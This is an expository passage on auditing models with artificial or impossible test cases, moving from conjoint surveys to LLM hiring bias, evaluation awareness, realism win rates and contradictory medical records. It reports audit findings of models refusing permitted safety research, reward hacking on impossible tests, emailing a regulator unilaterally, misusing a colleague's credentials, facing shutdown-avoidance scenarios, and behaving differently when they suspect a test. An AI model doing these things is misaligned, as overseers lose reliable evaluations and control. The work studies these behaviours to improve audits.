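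They recommend that researchers use substantive and statistical grounds, rather than worries about respondents' behaviour, to decide whether a study includes odd profiles. A substantive ground might be wanting to separate the effect of a candidate's party from that of the candidate's policies, and a statistical one might be wanting the profiles to match a real population.

The second of these grounds matters even if nobody reacts to oddness, because attentive answers about unlikely candidates can still distort the average unless people weigh attributes entirely separately. In the reanalysis by de la Cuesta and colleagues, the effect of a candidate's gender depended on the rest of the profile, which suggests that people don't weigh attributes entirely separately.

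### Who took part and how odd the profiles were

The 147 respondents were not typical of the United States population. About two thirds were students at the university, and the rest lived nearby. Their median age was 26, and 79% were Democrats or leaned Democratic. Bansak and Jenke argue that these respondents, sitting in front of an eye tracker, probably paid more attention than most survey takers and so were more likely to notice odd profiles. If they didn't react to those profiles, other people may be even less likely to react.

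This argument counters the concern that people fixate on contradictions, but it is weaker against the concern that they stop making an effort, because people who are paid $20 and know their eyes are being tracked are unlikely to click through at random. The German students answered online and could leave at any time, so their low dropout rate is better evidence about effort.

Few of the combinations were strictly impossible. Of the 40 listed in Bansak and Jenke's appendix, 22 are merely incongruent, and most of the 18 "nonsensical" ones could also occur. A 25-year-old can serve in the House of Representatives, a few US states let people qualify as lawyers without law school, and in many countries medicine is an undergraduate degree. The clearest exceptions are the 25-year-old senator, since the US Constitution sets a minimum age of 30, and the doctor with only a high-school education. Nothing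 on the list is as contradictory as a pregnant man or a person who finished school before being born. The study therefore provides a lot of evidence about implausible cases but very little about impossible ones.

The researchers also did not ask respondents which profiles seemed odd. They chose combinations that had worried other researchers, and acknowledge that some respondents may have seen nothing strange in a refugee from France, for example. The table format may also have helped hide contradictions, since conflicting facts could be several rows apart. A contradiction is harder to overlook in a vignette that calls someone an unqualified lawyer.

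### Why the result may not hold for models

These experiments do not show that a machine-learning model would respond to odd profiles as people do. If people are largely unaffected because they weigh attributes separately, the result should hold only for models that also weigh them separately. The twelve-cell triage model does not, because the effect of pregnancy on its output depends on the patient's sex.

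People can also draw on general knowledge when two facts clash. A respondent who has never heard of a doctor without a degree still knows roughly what doctors do and what a degree is worth. A model trained only on hospital records lacks this knowledge, so its output for an unfamiliar combination depends on how it happens to extrapolate. A language model has learned from far more text, but it may treat a contradictory profile as a sign that someone is testing it.

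Surveys have some protection against the effects of contradictory profiles because they average over people. If a contradiction makes some respondents harsher and others more lenient, the two reactions partly cancel out. Bansak and Jenke mention this as one way their study could have missed real effects. Audits often lack this protection because they test a single model, which may react to the same contradiction in the same direction every time.

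An auditor can test for such reactions by repeating Bansak and Jenke's comparison on the model, with separate estimates for profiles with few odd combinations and for those with many. Precision is much less of a problem with a model than with human respondents. Reducing a margin of error from 10 points to 1 takes about 100 times as many choices, or roughly 220,000 here. A language model can make that many, whereas each of the 147 respondents would have had to make 1,500 in the combined condition alone.

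## How language models respond to artificial cases

A test prompt can differ from real use in three ways that are easy to confuse. It may lack the background that a real employer or hospital would supply. It may look staged, as if someone wrote it to test the model. Or it may contradict itself, as the record of a pregnant man does. These problems can occur separately. For example, a prompt with no background can describe an ordinary applicant, and real hospital software can send a model a contradictory record.

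A language model can react to any artificial feature of a test case, because its output depends on the whole prompt, not just the attributes the auditor varied. The artificiality then acts as an unintended extra treatment. Researchers have studied bare and staged prompts intensively since 2025, but they have studied prompts that contain contradictions much less.

### Hiring prompts with and without a company

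In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested whether results from bare prompts hold in more realistic ones. They gave models just over a hundred real information technology résumés, changed the names to signal race and gender, and asked whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias, and the main results average over the four.

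In the simple version, the four open models' interview rates for Black and white candidates differed by about 2 percentage points or less. The researchers then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its public careers page. With details of the technology company Meta, the gap for Mistral Small 24B grew to 11 points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points. Across all the tests, gaps reached 12 points when averaged over the four instructions, and 15 points for some individual combinations of model, context and instruction.

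Every gap favoured Black candidates over white ones or women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the language about diversity from Meta's careers page caused the gaps, but the gaps were about as large after they removed it.

The details also interacted. When the three commercial models had to reason step by step before answering, the gap found with Meta's description disappeared. It returned when the researchers added an instruction that only candidates in the top 10% should get an interview. For this condition they replaced Claude 4 Sonnet with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because the newer model rejected nearly everyone. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the demographic signal changed, but its explanations never mentioned race or gender.

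In the gap formula from earlier, z is the setting of everything except the attribute of interest, which includes the company description and the hiring standard. A bare prompt omits both, so it tests only settings that are rare in real hiring. Importance weights can't correct for this, as with any input missing from a grid.

These results don't show that the models recognised the bare prompts as tests. A change in the threshold for inviting candidates could explain part of the difference. If a model invites almost every candidate, invitation rates can't differ much between groups. A stricter standard may put more candidates near the borderline, where a small preference can decide the outcome.

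### Why an internal change carried over

Karvonen and Marks also tried to remove the bias by editing the models' activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. They first ran the models on the synthetic decision prompts of Tamkin and colleagues, and averaged the activations for each group. The difference between the two averages, after rescaling, gives a direction u of length one that tracks race or gender. Let b be the midpoint between the two groups' average positions along u. During the hiring task, the researchers replaced each activation v with

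v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b) u,

where ⟨v, u⟩ is the position of v along u. The new position is ⟨v, u⟩ − (⟨v, u⟩ − b) = b, whatever the old one was. If the average for one group was 3 and for the other −1, for example, everyone now has the value 1. The researchers did this for race and gender at every layer and every word fragment.

In the realistic prompts, the edit reduced the gaps to less than 1 point in most cases and less than 2.5 points in all of them. It also worked when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni network, in a comparison of two historically Black colleges (Howard and Morehouse) with Georgetown and Emory. The edit lowered scores on a general knowledge test by between 0.1 and 3.7 points.

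The instructions against bias failed to carry over to realistic prompts because their effect depended on the rest of the prompt. An instruction that produces equal treatment in a short prompt may have less influence when the prompt also includes a page about the company and a demand for exceptional candidates. The edit removes the difference along the direction that represents race, so it doesn't depend on how the model weighs one instruction against others. If the model represents race in much the same way in synthetic and realistic prompts, the edit leaves little racial difference to affect later steps, whatever the context. The synthetic prompts were therefore useful for finding where the models represented race, even though they were a poor guide to how much the models discriminated.

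This is an example of the shared internal computation that, as discussed earlier, might justify learning from artificial cases. It needed checking on realistic prompts because such transfer isn't guaranteed. Karvonen and Marks cite an earlier study by Nguyen and Tan in which a similar edit removed only about half the bias and worked poorly across different prompt templates. The method requires access to a model's internals, so Karvonen and Marks could apply it only to the open models.

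### Scenarios that look staged

In Petri, the Anthropic tool introduced earlier, an auditor model tests another model, called the target. The auditor works from a short description of the scenario, called a seed instruction. It plays the user and invents the setting, including the output of any software the target tries to run. A third model judges the transcript. An invented setting can easily seem artificial, for instance when a file of incriminating emails is exactly where the target will look.

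Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, the audit will overstate how well it behaves in use. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added two countermeasures. A realism classifier checks each of the auditor's actions and prompts the auditor to rewrite any that look implausible. The developers also rewrote the seed instructions, adding concrete background and making opportunities for bad behaviour subtler.

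On Claude models, the classifier and the rewritten seeds together reduced evaluation awareness by a median of 47.3%, compared with 37.2% for the classifier alone and 21.7% for the rewritten seeds alone. These are relative reductions, so a model that had recognised 20% of its tests would still recognise more than 10%. The developers worked only with awareness that models put into words, and had no firm evidence of how much unspoken awareness had fallen.

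When audits were made more realistic, most target models misbehaved about as often as before, but several took less initiative. Anthropic thinks some models probably missed opportunities that had become less obvious. A drop in misbehaviour after an audit becomes more realistic may therefore mean that the target had less chance to misbehave.

### The realism win rate

To capture awareness that models don't express, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, used the realism win rate. A judge model compares an audit transcript with one from actual use and decides which is more realistic. The win rate is

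(pairs in which the judge chooses the audit transcript) / (all pairs).

A judge that could not tell the two apart would produce a rate of about 50%.

The main experiment used five scenarios in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to fix a bug. Each included a software test that was impossible to pass and an instruction not to change the tests. This tempts the model to reward hack, which means meeting the formal goal by cheating. With the standard version of Petri, the win rate over 50 audits was 4.6%. It rose to 32.8% when the auditor could use real system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives), real tool definitions and real codebases.

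Despite this improvement, the rate of reward hacking did not change significantly. For the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 it rose slightly, with large uncertainty. This is mildly encouraging for earlier audits, since more artificial settings seem to have produced similar behaviour in this case. But the judge still identified about two thirds of the more realistic audits as tests. Kissane and colleagues note that models might change their behaviour only when they are almost certain whether they are being tested.

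Adding real resources did not help when the task itself was suspicious. In another scenario, the target learned that it would soon be shut down and had an opportunity to prevent this. With the original seed, the win rate stayed near 0% even when real resources were added. A more detailed and realistic seed raised it to 15.0%, and adding the resources to that seed raised it to 19.3%.

The judge, Sonnet 4.5, was also suspicious of real conversations. When Kissane and colleagues compared real transcripts with each other, it tended to pick those with harmful requests as the tests. An auditor who removes everything a model finds suspicious would therefore remove some real cases. For this reason, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, separate evaluation awareness caused by the task from evaluation awareness caused by the environment. If dangerous requests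 also make a model suspicious in use, an audit with the same mix of requests can still represent its behaviour.

Making individual messages more realistic has a limited effect. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism*, a companion study, gave the auditor a tool that imitates messages from real users. The win rate for the first message rose from 23% to 47%, close to chance, but the win rate for whole audits did not improve. The judge cited unrealistic user behaviour in 7% of transcripts instead of 21%, but it still cited harmful subject matter and overly neat development. It also cited harmful subject matter as a reason to doubt real conversations, but rarely cited neat development there. An auditor can therefore treat overly neat development as a fault of the test, but harmful subject matter is not necessarily one.

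### Four crossed factors at the UK AI Security Institute

Souly and colleagues, at the British government's AI Security Institute, built their scenarios by combining factors. The target model worked as a research assistant inside an AI company. The researchers varied the purpose of the research, the activity (such as generating training data), whether the research concerned the target itself or another model, and whether the target worked alone or with a user.

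The researchers first tested the simulated environment separately from the tasks, by summarising real coding sessions and running the same kinds of task in simulation. Models could barely distinguish the simulated sessions from the real ones, and the best model was 62% accurate. The models still recognised the scenarios designed to tempt them into sabotage, often because these were more sensitive than ordinary work.

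The researchers found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused to help with the research, mainly because of its purpose. The overall refusal rate was the same when the models faced no threat that the research would alter the target itself. Sonnet 4.5 also refused outside the audit, when one of the researchers asked it to help format text that described the scenarios. This is anecdotal evidence that the behaviour wasn't limited to artificial settings.

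Without extended reasoning, the Opus preview mentioned the possibility of a test in 12.7% of cases and Sonnet 4.5 in 26.5%. With reasoning, the figures were 17.1% and 36.3%. These mentions were more common for safety research than for ordinary research, and the threat to alter the target generally made the Opus preview more suspicious. This creates a problem for comparisons between cells. Let a(x) be the probability that the model treats input x as a test, r(x) its response when it takes the input as real, and s(x) its response when it doesn't. The audit then measures

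f(x) = [1 − a(x)] r(x) + a(x) s(x).

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the cases it treats as real and in none of those it treats as possible tests. If it treats 10% of cases without a threat and 40% of cases with one as possible tests, the audit finds misbehaviour in 9% of cases without a threat and 6% of cases with one. The threat appears to reduce misbehaviour by 3 percentage points, although it has no effect in cases the model treats as real. If the model treated 40% of cases as possible tests in both conditions, the false effect would disappear, but both measured rates would be too low.

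The distortion in the institute's audit may be small, because a model that mentions a possible test often continues with the task as if it were real. The auditor model can also distort the results, since it improvises the details. Souly and colleagues found that it sometimes turned a harmless task into a troubling one, for example by changing research on mathematical ability into teaching models to solve pupils' homework for them. Crossing four factors in the instructions therefore doesn't guarantee that everything else in the conversations stays fixed.

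### Buying realism with more computation

In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (September 2026), Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues tried two further approaches. In the first, critique refinement, the auditor drafts four versions of its next action. A copy of the target criticises each version, the auditor revises it twice, and another copy of the target picks the most realistic result. The second approach places the target inside a real coding program, such as Claude Code, so that its instructions and tools match those in actual use. The table shows how each approach changed the realism win rate.

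| Target | Critique refinement, 149 scenarios | Real coding program, 24 coding scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% → 26% | 9% → 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% → 7% | 2% → 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% → 6% | 0.1% → 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% → 23% | 1% → 3% |

Both methods helped, and combining them helped more in coding scenarios, but most of the audits remained easy to recognise.

Critique refinement also raised scores for worrying behaviour for three of the models and lowered them for GPT-5.5. In the original audits, much of GPT-5.5's worrying behaviour consisted of drastic steps, such as emailing a regulator, after it had found clear wrongdoing, been bluntly ordered to ignore it and had no human to contact. These circumstances never occurred together in the more realistic audits, and GPT-5.5 raised its concerns through normal channels. Sonnet 4.6, which had refused openly harmful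 requests, more often went along with harm that was part of routine work or built up gradually.

The auditor also followed its seed instructions less closely, particularly when GPT-5.5 supplied the criticism. The gains in realism persisted among scenarios where it followed them as closely as before. However, behaviour changed partly because the situations were different, so the results don't show how the same model would respond if the same situation only looked more real.

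Ahlqvist and colleagues let the auditor continue for 235 turns instead of 30 and try several versions of a scenario, at roughly the same cost as critique refinement. The most worrying versions revealed more misbehaviour than critique refinement did, but were less realistic. Longer searches are therefore better for finding failures, while critique refinement is more useful if the main worry is that a model behaves well only in tests.

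### Continuing a real session

In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (November 2026), Lim and Neo started from real coding sessions, so they had to invent little of the material. They cut each session at a natural point and let an auditor continue it for up to three exchanges. One scenario contained only questions, to test whether the model would make changes nobody had requested. In another, the model's own password or access key had failed and a colleague's was available. The third required an edit to a write-protected file.

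Combining three models, three scenarios and 100 sessions gave 900 audits. On a subset of 90, the realism win rate was 0.42, compared with 0.43 for the original sessions (95% confidence interval for the difference: −0.040 to 0.015). Audits built from scratch had a win rate of 0.29. In five of the 900 continuations, a model expressed some doubt that the situation was real, but no model said it was in a test. The detector also flagged one of the 100 original sessions.

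The near-tie may overstate how realistic the invented exchanges are, because the judge receives a transcript that begins with real material, and a few invented exchanges could be hard to spot after a long, genuine session. The comparison also used only ten original sessions, and differences between those sessions accounted for 92% of the variation in win rates. Even so, the target receives the same real material before the test begins, so this kind of realism is sensible for the method's purpose.

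The behaviour the auditors were looking for occurred in 1% to 94% of test cases, depending on the model and scenario. These rates don't show how often it occurs in use. Few real sessions contain a failed login next to a colleague's credentials, and an auditor would need to know how few before estimating how often a model misuses those credentials.

### Doubts about the realism win rate

Achu Menon tested the measure in March and April 2026 and found that it depends on the order in which the judge receives the transcripts. With Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, an audit was 30 to 43 percentage points more likely to win when it came second. With Opus 4.5, the difference was 7 to 9 points. The order also affected the judge's explanations. For example, Sonnet 4.5 described one transcript as a carefully constructed evaluation when it came first, but as genuine research when it came second.

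Showing each pair in both orders balances a judge's position bias but does not remove its effect on the win rate. Suppose a judge picks the second transcript in 40% of pairs without comparing the two, and is right in all the others. It will pick the audit as more realistic 40% of the time when the audit comes second and never when it comes first. The audit's balanced win rate is then 20%, even though the judge recognises the audit whenever it compares the transcripts. A weak judge can therefore make an audit seem more realistic than it is.

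Menon also asked the judges to score transcripts one at a time. Every audit scored lower on average than every real transcript, which would imply a win rate of 0%. In balanced pairs, however, the audits won between 28% and 45% of the time with Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, and between 4.4% and 7% with Opus 4.5. Scoring single transcripts also has problems, since Kissane and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.5 sometimes confidently labelled real coding sessions as tests. Menon used only ten audits and ten real conversations, and recommends using the win rate alongside other measures.

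The choice of real transcripts also matters, because a dangerous scenario is easy to pick out among routine coding sessions, however well the auditor builds it. Lim and Neo handle this better than most by measuring how often the original sessions win against other real sessions. Their rate of 43% is a more useful target than the theoretical 50%.

Even a perfect win rate would not quite measure evaluation awareness, because the judge is told that one transcript is a test and can look for clues, while the target is working on its task. Ahlqvist and colleagues therefore treat a model's statements that it is being tested as a lower bound on its recognition of tests, and its ability to sort transcripts on request as closer to an upper bound.

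### Inputs that contradict themselves

None of this work shows what a model does with an impossible case. A staged scenario may be consistent, and a model can take a contradictory record for a real record that contains an error. An auditor needs to know whether the model answers as though nothing were wrong, objects, or silently resolves the conflict by ignoring or changing one of the facts.

Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026), in *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, come closest to varying contradiction alone. They gave 16 open models chains of rules such as "if A then B, if B then C", with random labels in place of real words. They told the models that the first item was true and asked whether the last one was. With no contradiction, most models answered almost perfectly, even on 128-step chains. The researchers then took a five-step chain, added a statement that an item in the middle was false,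 and counted "Indeterminate" as the correct answer.

The seven models trained to give short, direct answers almost never chose "Indeterminate". They usually answered "True", as if there were no contradiction. The nine models trained to reason before answering chose "Indeterminate" between 7.5% and 72.5% of the time. The position of the contradiction mattered for some of them. One small version of DeepSeek-R1 gave the expected answer in 90% of trials when the contradiction came last and in 55% when it came first, while two larger models did better when it came first. The order of facts in a patient record could also affect which contradictions a model detects.

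A model that didn't answer "Indeterminate" may still have noticed the contradiction. The prompt contained no instruction to use this label when rules conflict, and in classical logic any conclusion follows from contradictory premises, which would justify answering "True". The study also didn't test any of the leading commercial models.

Other experiments suggest that models' responses depend heavily on which answers are available to them. *Silent Commitment Failure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (2026) gives an example in which John is taller than Mary and Mary is taller than John. When asked who was taller, three small models all answered "John". In *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025), the prompt explicitly allowed models to point out that a set of spatial relations was inconsistent. On 380 such sets, GPT-4o did so 15% of the time, DeepSeek-R1 58% and o4-mini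 99%.

Inviting a model to object can produce false alarms. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) studied questions with false premises, which are related to contradictions but not the same. Under an ordinary prompt, the tested model explicitly challenged none of the false premises. When told to challenge them, it challenged 74%, but also 57% of sound questions. A second model, Qwen2.5-7B, challenged 76% of the false premises and 78% of the sound questions, so its objections did not help distinguish the two. An audit that counts objections to impossible records should therefore also count objections to ordinary ones.

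Enabling reasoning doesn't reliably make language models better at challenging nonsensical questions. Arena, which runs public comparisons of language models, found that GPT-4o pushed back on 12% of such questions and GPT-5.4 on 48%, but that enabling reasoning made several families of models worse at this. Arena suggests that training in reasoning may teach models to try to solve whatever problem they receive.

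Studies with more realistic material usually mix contradictions with other changes. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) altered the documents or questions in question-answering tasks to introduce six kinds of defect, including contradiction. Models had to give either an answer or a code for the defect. The best model on tasks with one document identified the correct reason for refusing in 73.0% of cases, and the best on tasks with several documents did so in 47.4%. GPT-4o missed few defects but also refused over 60% of the questions it should have answered. These results cover all six kinds of defect, so they don't show how models respond to contradictions specifically.

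Pan, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine*, included physiologically impossible values among the changes they made to medical test questions. These values were effective at making models fail on both multiple-choice and open-ended questions. However, an attacking model chose and combined the changes over several rounds until the target model failed. The results show that impossible values can cause errors under repeated attack, but they do not show how a model responds to a single impossible record.

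The evidence on how models respond to impossible people in a factorial audit is therefore indirect. Logic puzzles isolate the contradiction but contain no person, while the more realistic studies mix several defects or adapt to the model's answers. *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) examines whether models register contradictions internally, using phrases such as "married bachelor", and finds separate internal directions for falsehood and impossibility. However, a model could represent a phrase as impossible and still answer without objecting.

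### What a silent repair does to an audit

Suppose a language model does the triage in the running example and receives the record of a pregnant man of 30. If it treats the sex as a mistake, it may score the patient as a pregnant woman and return 0.6. If it treats the pregnancy as a mistake, it may return 0.1, the score for a man of that age who is not pregnant. If it does each half the time, its average score is 0.35. The audit would then show that pregnant women of 30 score 0.25 higher than pregnant men of the same age, but that gap would reflect only how often the model made each correction.

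Dropping the runs in which a model objects to the input can make its behaviour look more stable than it is. If the model asks for clarification in 40 of 100 runs and the auditor drops those, the average covers only the 60 in which it guessed. The model may have repaired the input the same way in all 60.

*RPCBench* (2026), a benchmark of flawed requests for recommendations, sorts responses into four groups: no effective strategy, a repair or conditional answer, a request for clarification, and a refusal. A response that doesn't reveal the flaw automatically falls into the first group. A response that repaired the request without saying so would therefore fall into the same group as one that accepted the contradiction, although the two affect an audit differently.

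An auditor can look for silent repairs by also sending the repaired versions of the record. If the output for the pregnant man always matches the output for either a pregnant woman or a man who isn't pregnant, the model has probably discarded one of the facts. An output of 0.9 would match neither and need another explanation. Asking the model to restate the patient's details before it answers could be a more direct test, but the request might draw attention to the contradiction.

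Some records also have a sensible reading that the auditor overlooked. *Walk the Talk?* (2025), a study of whether models' explanations match their behaviour, edits a clinical question by changing the patient's gender and the result of a pregnancy test. It uses a prompt to get a yes-or-no judgement on whether each edited question is coherent. A man can test positive, because some testicular tumours produce the hormone that the test detects. A model that recommended an urgent examination for him would be using medical knowledge correctly, but an auditor who had classed the record as impossible might mistake the recommendation for bias or a malfunction.

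## Which implausible cases to exclude, keep or report separately

Hospitals do treat pregnant men, although the pregnant man in the triage grid has so far counted as impossible. *The Power and Limits of Classification* (Stroumsa, Roberts and colleagues, 2019) describes a 32-year-old transgender man who came to an emergency department with severe abdominal pain. His electronic record listed him as male. He told the triage nurse that he was transgender and that a home pregnancy test had been positive that morning. She ordered a blood test for pregnancy, but otherwise treated him as a man with abdominal pain who had stopped taking his blood-pressure medication, and classed him as non-urgent. Several hours later, doctors found that he was in labour and that the umbilical cord had slipped out ahead of the baby, who was stillborn. Stroumsa and colleagues think staff would almost surely have triaged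 a woman with the same symptoms more urgently, and that an earlier examination might have prevented the death.

Sam's record would fall in cell 11 of the triage grid (male, pregnant, aged 30). An auditor who deletes that cell can't find out whether the model would repeat the nurse's mistake.

### Real records that look impossible

Some odd records may be errors rather than descriptions of someone like Sam. In a letter to the *BMJ*, *The importance of knowing context of hospital episode statistics*, Brennan, Watson and colleagues (2012) reported over 17,000 male inpatient admissions to obstetric services in England in 2009–10, over 8,000 to gynaecology and nearly 20,000 male "midwife episodes". They suspected that at least some of these were data errors, caused in part by similar codes for different specialties.

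These figures count males whom a service treated, not pregnant men. The head of the hospital statistics programme replied with a letter headed *The riddle of the male obstetric patients: solved* (Roebuck, 2012). One explanation, from reader comments under FlowingData's *Why are so many men pregnant?* (2012), is that 96% of the cases were baby boys less than a week old. That figure is second-hand but plausible, since the letter did not limit these counts to adults. Another reader wrote that her husband had spent a night on an obstetric ward after nose and throat surgery because the hospital had no other bed.

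Pregnancy codes are a more direct test. Curtis, Inglesby and colleagues (2026), in *Pregnancy-Related Clinical Codes in Unlikely Populations in Primary Care*, searched the records of 47 million people aged 16 and over at English general practices. Between 0.1 and 0.4 of every 1,000 male patients, a few thousand men, had a recent code for pregnancy or birth. In practices using one of the two main software systems, the rate rose with age, the opposite of what real pregnancies would produce. The most common code among these men was "knee presentation", which means that a baby's knee emerges first during birth. The name doesn't mention a baby, so some practices may have put the code in their templates for patients with knee trouble. Staff may also have entered a pregnancy code when a man mentioned his partner's pregnancy.

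Some of the men with recorded pregnancies may really have been pregnant. According to *Transgender identity in young people and adults recorded in UK primary care*, the gender field in a large British database can mean either sex at birth or current gender, and researchers cannot tell which. A patient who changes their recorded gender gets a new NHS number, and information from the old record, which could include a past pregnancy, should move to the new one.

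*Identifying Pregnancies in Population‐Based Data Sources* (Limoncella, Girardi and colleagues, 2026) found about 2.7 million pregnancies in ten European collections of health records. In the collections with no restriction on gender, roughly 0.6 to 5 of every 1,000 pregnancies a year belonged to someone recorded as male. The researchers suggest that some of these people changed their recorded gender after the pregnancy and that others were already living as men. But in one Italian collection the number of these pregnancies fell from 173 in 2016 to 29 in 2017, which looks more like a change in record-keeping than in who became pregnant.

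Telling errors from unusual patients usually requires a person to read the full chart. *Implementation of Gender Identity and Assigned Sex at Birth Data Collection* describes nine patients whose entries for legal sex, sex assigned at birth and gender identity did not fit together. Chart reviews found that three were transgender and six were not. One of the six was a woman whose chart listed her husband's first name as her preferred name. Nine patients are too few for a reliable proportion, but deleting all nine as errors would have removed three transgender patients.

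Software can also keep real cases that look contradictory out of the data. Public Health England's *Ensuring pregnant trans men get equal quality care* (2020) describes Ryan, a transgender man whose hospital listed him as female because its system would not accept a pregnant male. The combination "male, pregnant" therefore has a share of zero in that hospital's records, even though such a patient exists. Similarly, three of the ten European collections contain no pregnant men because they included only people recorded as female.

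Researchers who want to keep people like Sam and Ryan may also let in errors. *Leveraging electronic health records to identify risk factors for recurrent pregnancy loss* included anyone with a record of pregnancy, whatever the gender field contained. In English general practice, the same rule would include elderly men with sore knees who were given a pregnancy code by mistake. Curtis and colleagues suggest checking how many patients qualify only because of a single obscure code, since a real birth usually generates several codes.

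### How to judge whether a case is plausible

The simplest method is a list of rules. *What to Remember, What to Reveal* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,000 fictional users to test how AI assistants store private information. Their profiles combine generated personal details with medical facts from a separate dataset, so contradictions could arise much as they do in a factorial grid. A language model then checked each profile, with instructions to flag it only if two or more fields were logically incompatible or the profile explicitly contradicted itself, and never because a value was "uncommon, atypical, or statistically unlikely". A second set of instructions covers preferences. A five-year-old doctor is a conflict, for example, but someone who has had knee surgery and likes running is not, because past surgery need not limit a person now.

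This is a sensible principle for an audit too, but some of the checks break it. One tells the model to flag pregnancy-related conditions in a male profile and prostate conditions in a female one, which would reject some transgender people. Another flags inconsistent nationality or citizenship fields, which a person with two passports could have. There is also a check for children with PhDs, though all the fictional users are at least 18. Other people can read the rules and find such mistakes, but rules miss any contradiction that their author did not think of.

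An auditor could instead accept every combination that appears in real records. This doesn't rely on anyone's assumptions about what is possible, but a sample can easily miss rare patients. If a combination is absent from n randomly chosen records, its true share could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence, or 1.5% of patients for 200 records. Using more records reduces this problem but brings in more errors, such as the knee codes. Requiring each combination to appear a minimum number of times doesn't remove an error that a template repeats thousands of times, and it may well remove the rare patients.

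Density models estimate how common each combination is, including combinations missing from the sample, and the auditor excludes those below a cut-off. The result depends on what the model assumes. At the original triage hospital, 55% of patients are female, 5% are pregnant, and 40% are in each of the two adult age groups. A model that treats sex, pregnancy and age as independent would estimate the share of pregnant women aged 30 as 0.55 × 0.05 × 0.40 = 1.1%, and would give the same estimate for pregnant women aged 75, so no cut-off could separate them. A model that includes the link between age and pregnancy would do better, but with dozens of attributes almost every complete record is rare, so a low estimate is weak evidence that a record is impossible.

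People can recognise contradictions that no rule covers, but they also reject cases they haven't seen before. A laboratory rejected Ryan's blood sample, apparently because it came with a man's name, and his hospital now warns laboratories in advance. Language models are cheaper than human judges but can make the same mistake, since much of their training text assumes that pregnant patients are women. A judge also has to see every case, and in the medical exam study described earlier, the automated judge never rated the patients whom a script had made both male and female. Before relying on a judge, an auditor can test it on known errors and on records of real but unusual patients, and count its mistakes on each.

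Mase and colleagues point out that no method reliably identifies the edge of the data's support. The auditor should therefore record the reason for each label and check whether relabelling a disputed cell changes the conclusions.

### What exclusion does to an effect

Excluding combinations also changes which comparisons are possible. In *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis* (2014), Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto asked people to choose between fictional immigrants to the United States. They randomised the immigrants' attributes with two restrictions. Immigrants fleeing persecution could come only from countries where that was plausible, such as Iraq or Sudan, and those in highly skilled jobs, such as doctors, had to have at least two years of college.

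The second restriction makes occupation and education correlated, because everyone without college is in a less skilled job. A simple comparison of doctors with shop assistants would therefore partly measure the effect of education. To avoid this, Hainmueller and colleagues define the AMCE only over settings that the design allows for both values of the attribute. If Z is the set of those settings, the effect of changing an attribute from t₀ to t₁ is

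AMCE = Σ [E(Y | t₁, z) − E(Y | t₀, z)] × p(z | z in Z),

where the sum runs over every z in Z, E(Y | t, z) is the average response to a profile with value t at setting z, and the weights add up to one.

The next table applies this to an invented model that decides whether to admit an immigrant. The five allowed profiles are equally common.

| Education | Shop assistant | Doctor | Effect of being a doctor |
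|---|---|---|---|
| No college | 30% | Excluded | Undefined |
| Two years of college | 40% | 55% | +15 points |
| Degree | 50% | 75% | +25 points |
| Average of allowed profiles | 40% | 65% | +25 points |
| Average of the two shared levels | 45% | 65% | +20 points |

The correct restricted effect is 20 points. The simple difference of 25 points is too large because the average for shop assistants includes people without college. A regression with a separate term for each level of education would also give 20 points here.

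The restriction also affects the results for education. Going from no college to two years raises the admission rate by 10 points, but this figure covers only shop assistants. Going from two years to a degree raises it by 10 points for shop assistants and 20 for doctors, an average of 15. Both steps have the same effect for shop assistants, so the gap between 10 and 15 comes from including doctors in the second figure and doesn't show that the second step has a larger effect in general.

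Hainmueller and colleagues note that researchers who remove combinations cannot analyse effects involving them without a further assumption, such as that the effect is the same everywhere. The table gives a reason to doubt that assumption, since the effect of being a doctor differs between the two education levels that can be compared. If a real application later arrives from a doctor recorded as having "no college", perhaps because a clerk did not recognise a foreign qualification, the audit provides no evidence about it, and importance weights cannot make up for the missing data.

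This loss is acceptable for some combinations. When Rahul and colleagues limited which castes could go with which religions, they gave up comparisons that had little meaning. The loss is harder to accept for the 22 emergency patients whom Young and Matthews left unpaired, because some real patients, like Sam, have a recorded sex that doesn't match their condition.

### Covering every allowed pair

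An auditor looking for failures may not need to test every allowed combination of inputs. Software testers often use pairwise testing, which relies on the idea that many faults appear when two particular settings occur together. They choose a small set of tests that covers every allowed pair of values at least once and includes no forbidden pair.

Suppose the triage model also uses how the patient arrived and how bad the pain is, each with two values. The full grid has 48 cells. The auditor now accepts pregnant men but forbids pregnancy at ages 8 and 75, which leaves 32 cells. These contain 46 allowed pairs of values, and seven tests cover them all.

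| Test | Sex | Age | Pregnant | Arrival | Pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Female | 8 | No | Ambulance | Mild |
| 2 | Male | 8 | No | Walk-in | Severe |
| 3 | Female | 30 | Yes | Ambulance | Severe |
| 4 | Male | 30 | Yes | Walk-in | Mild |
| 5 | Female | 30 | No | Walk-in | Mild |
| 6 | Female | 75 | No | Walk-in | Severe |
| 7 | Male | 75 | No | Ambulance | Mild |

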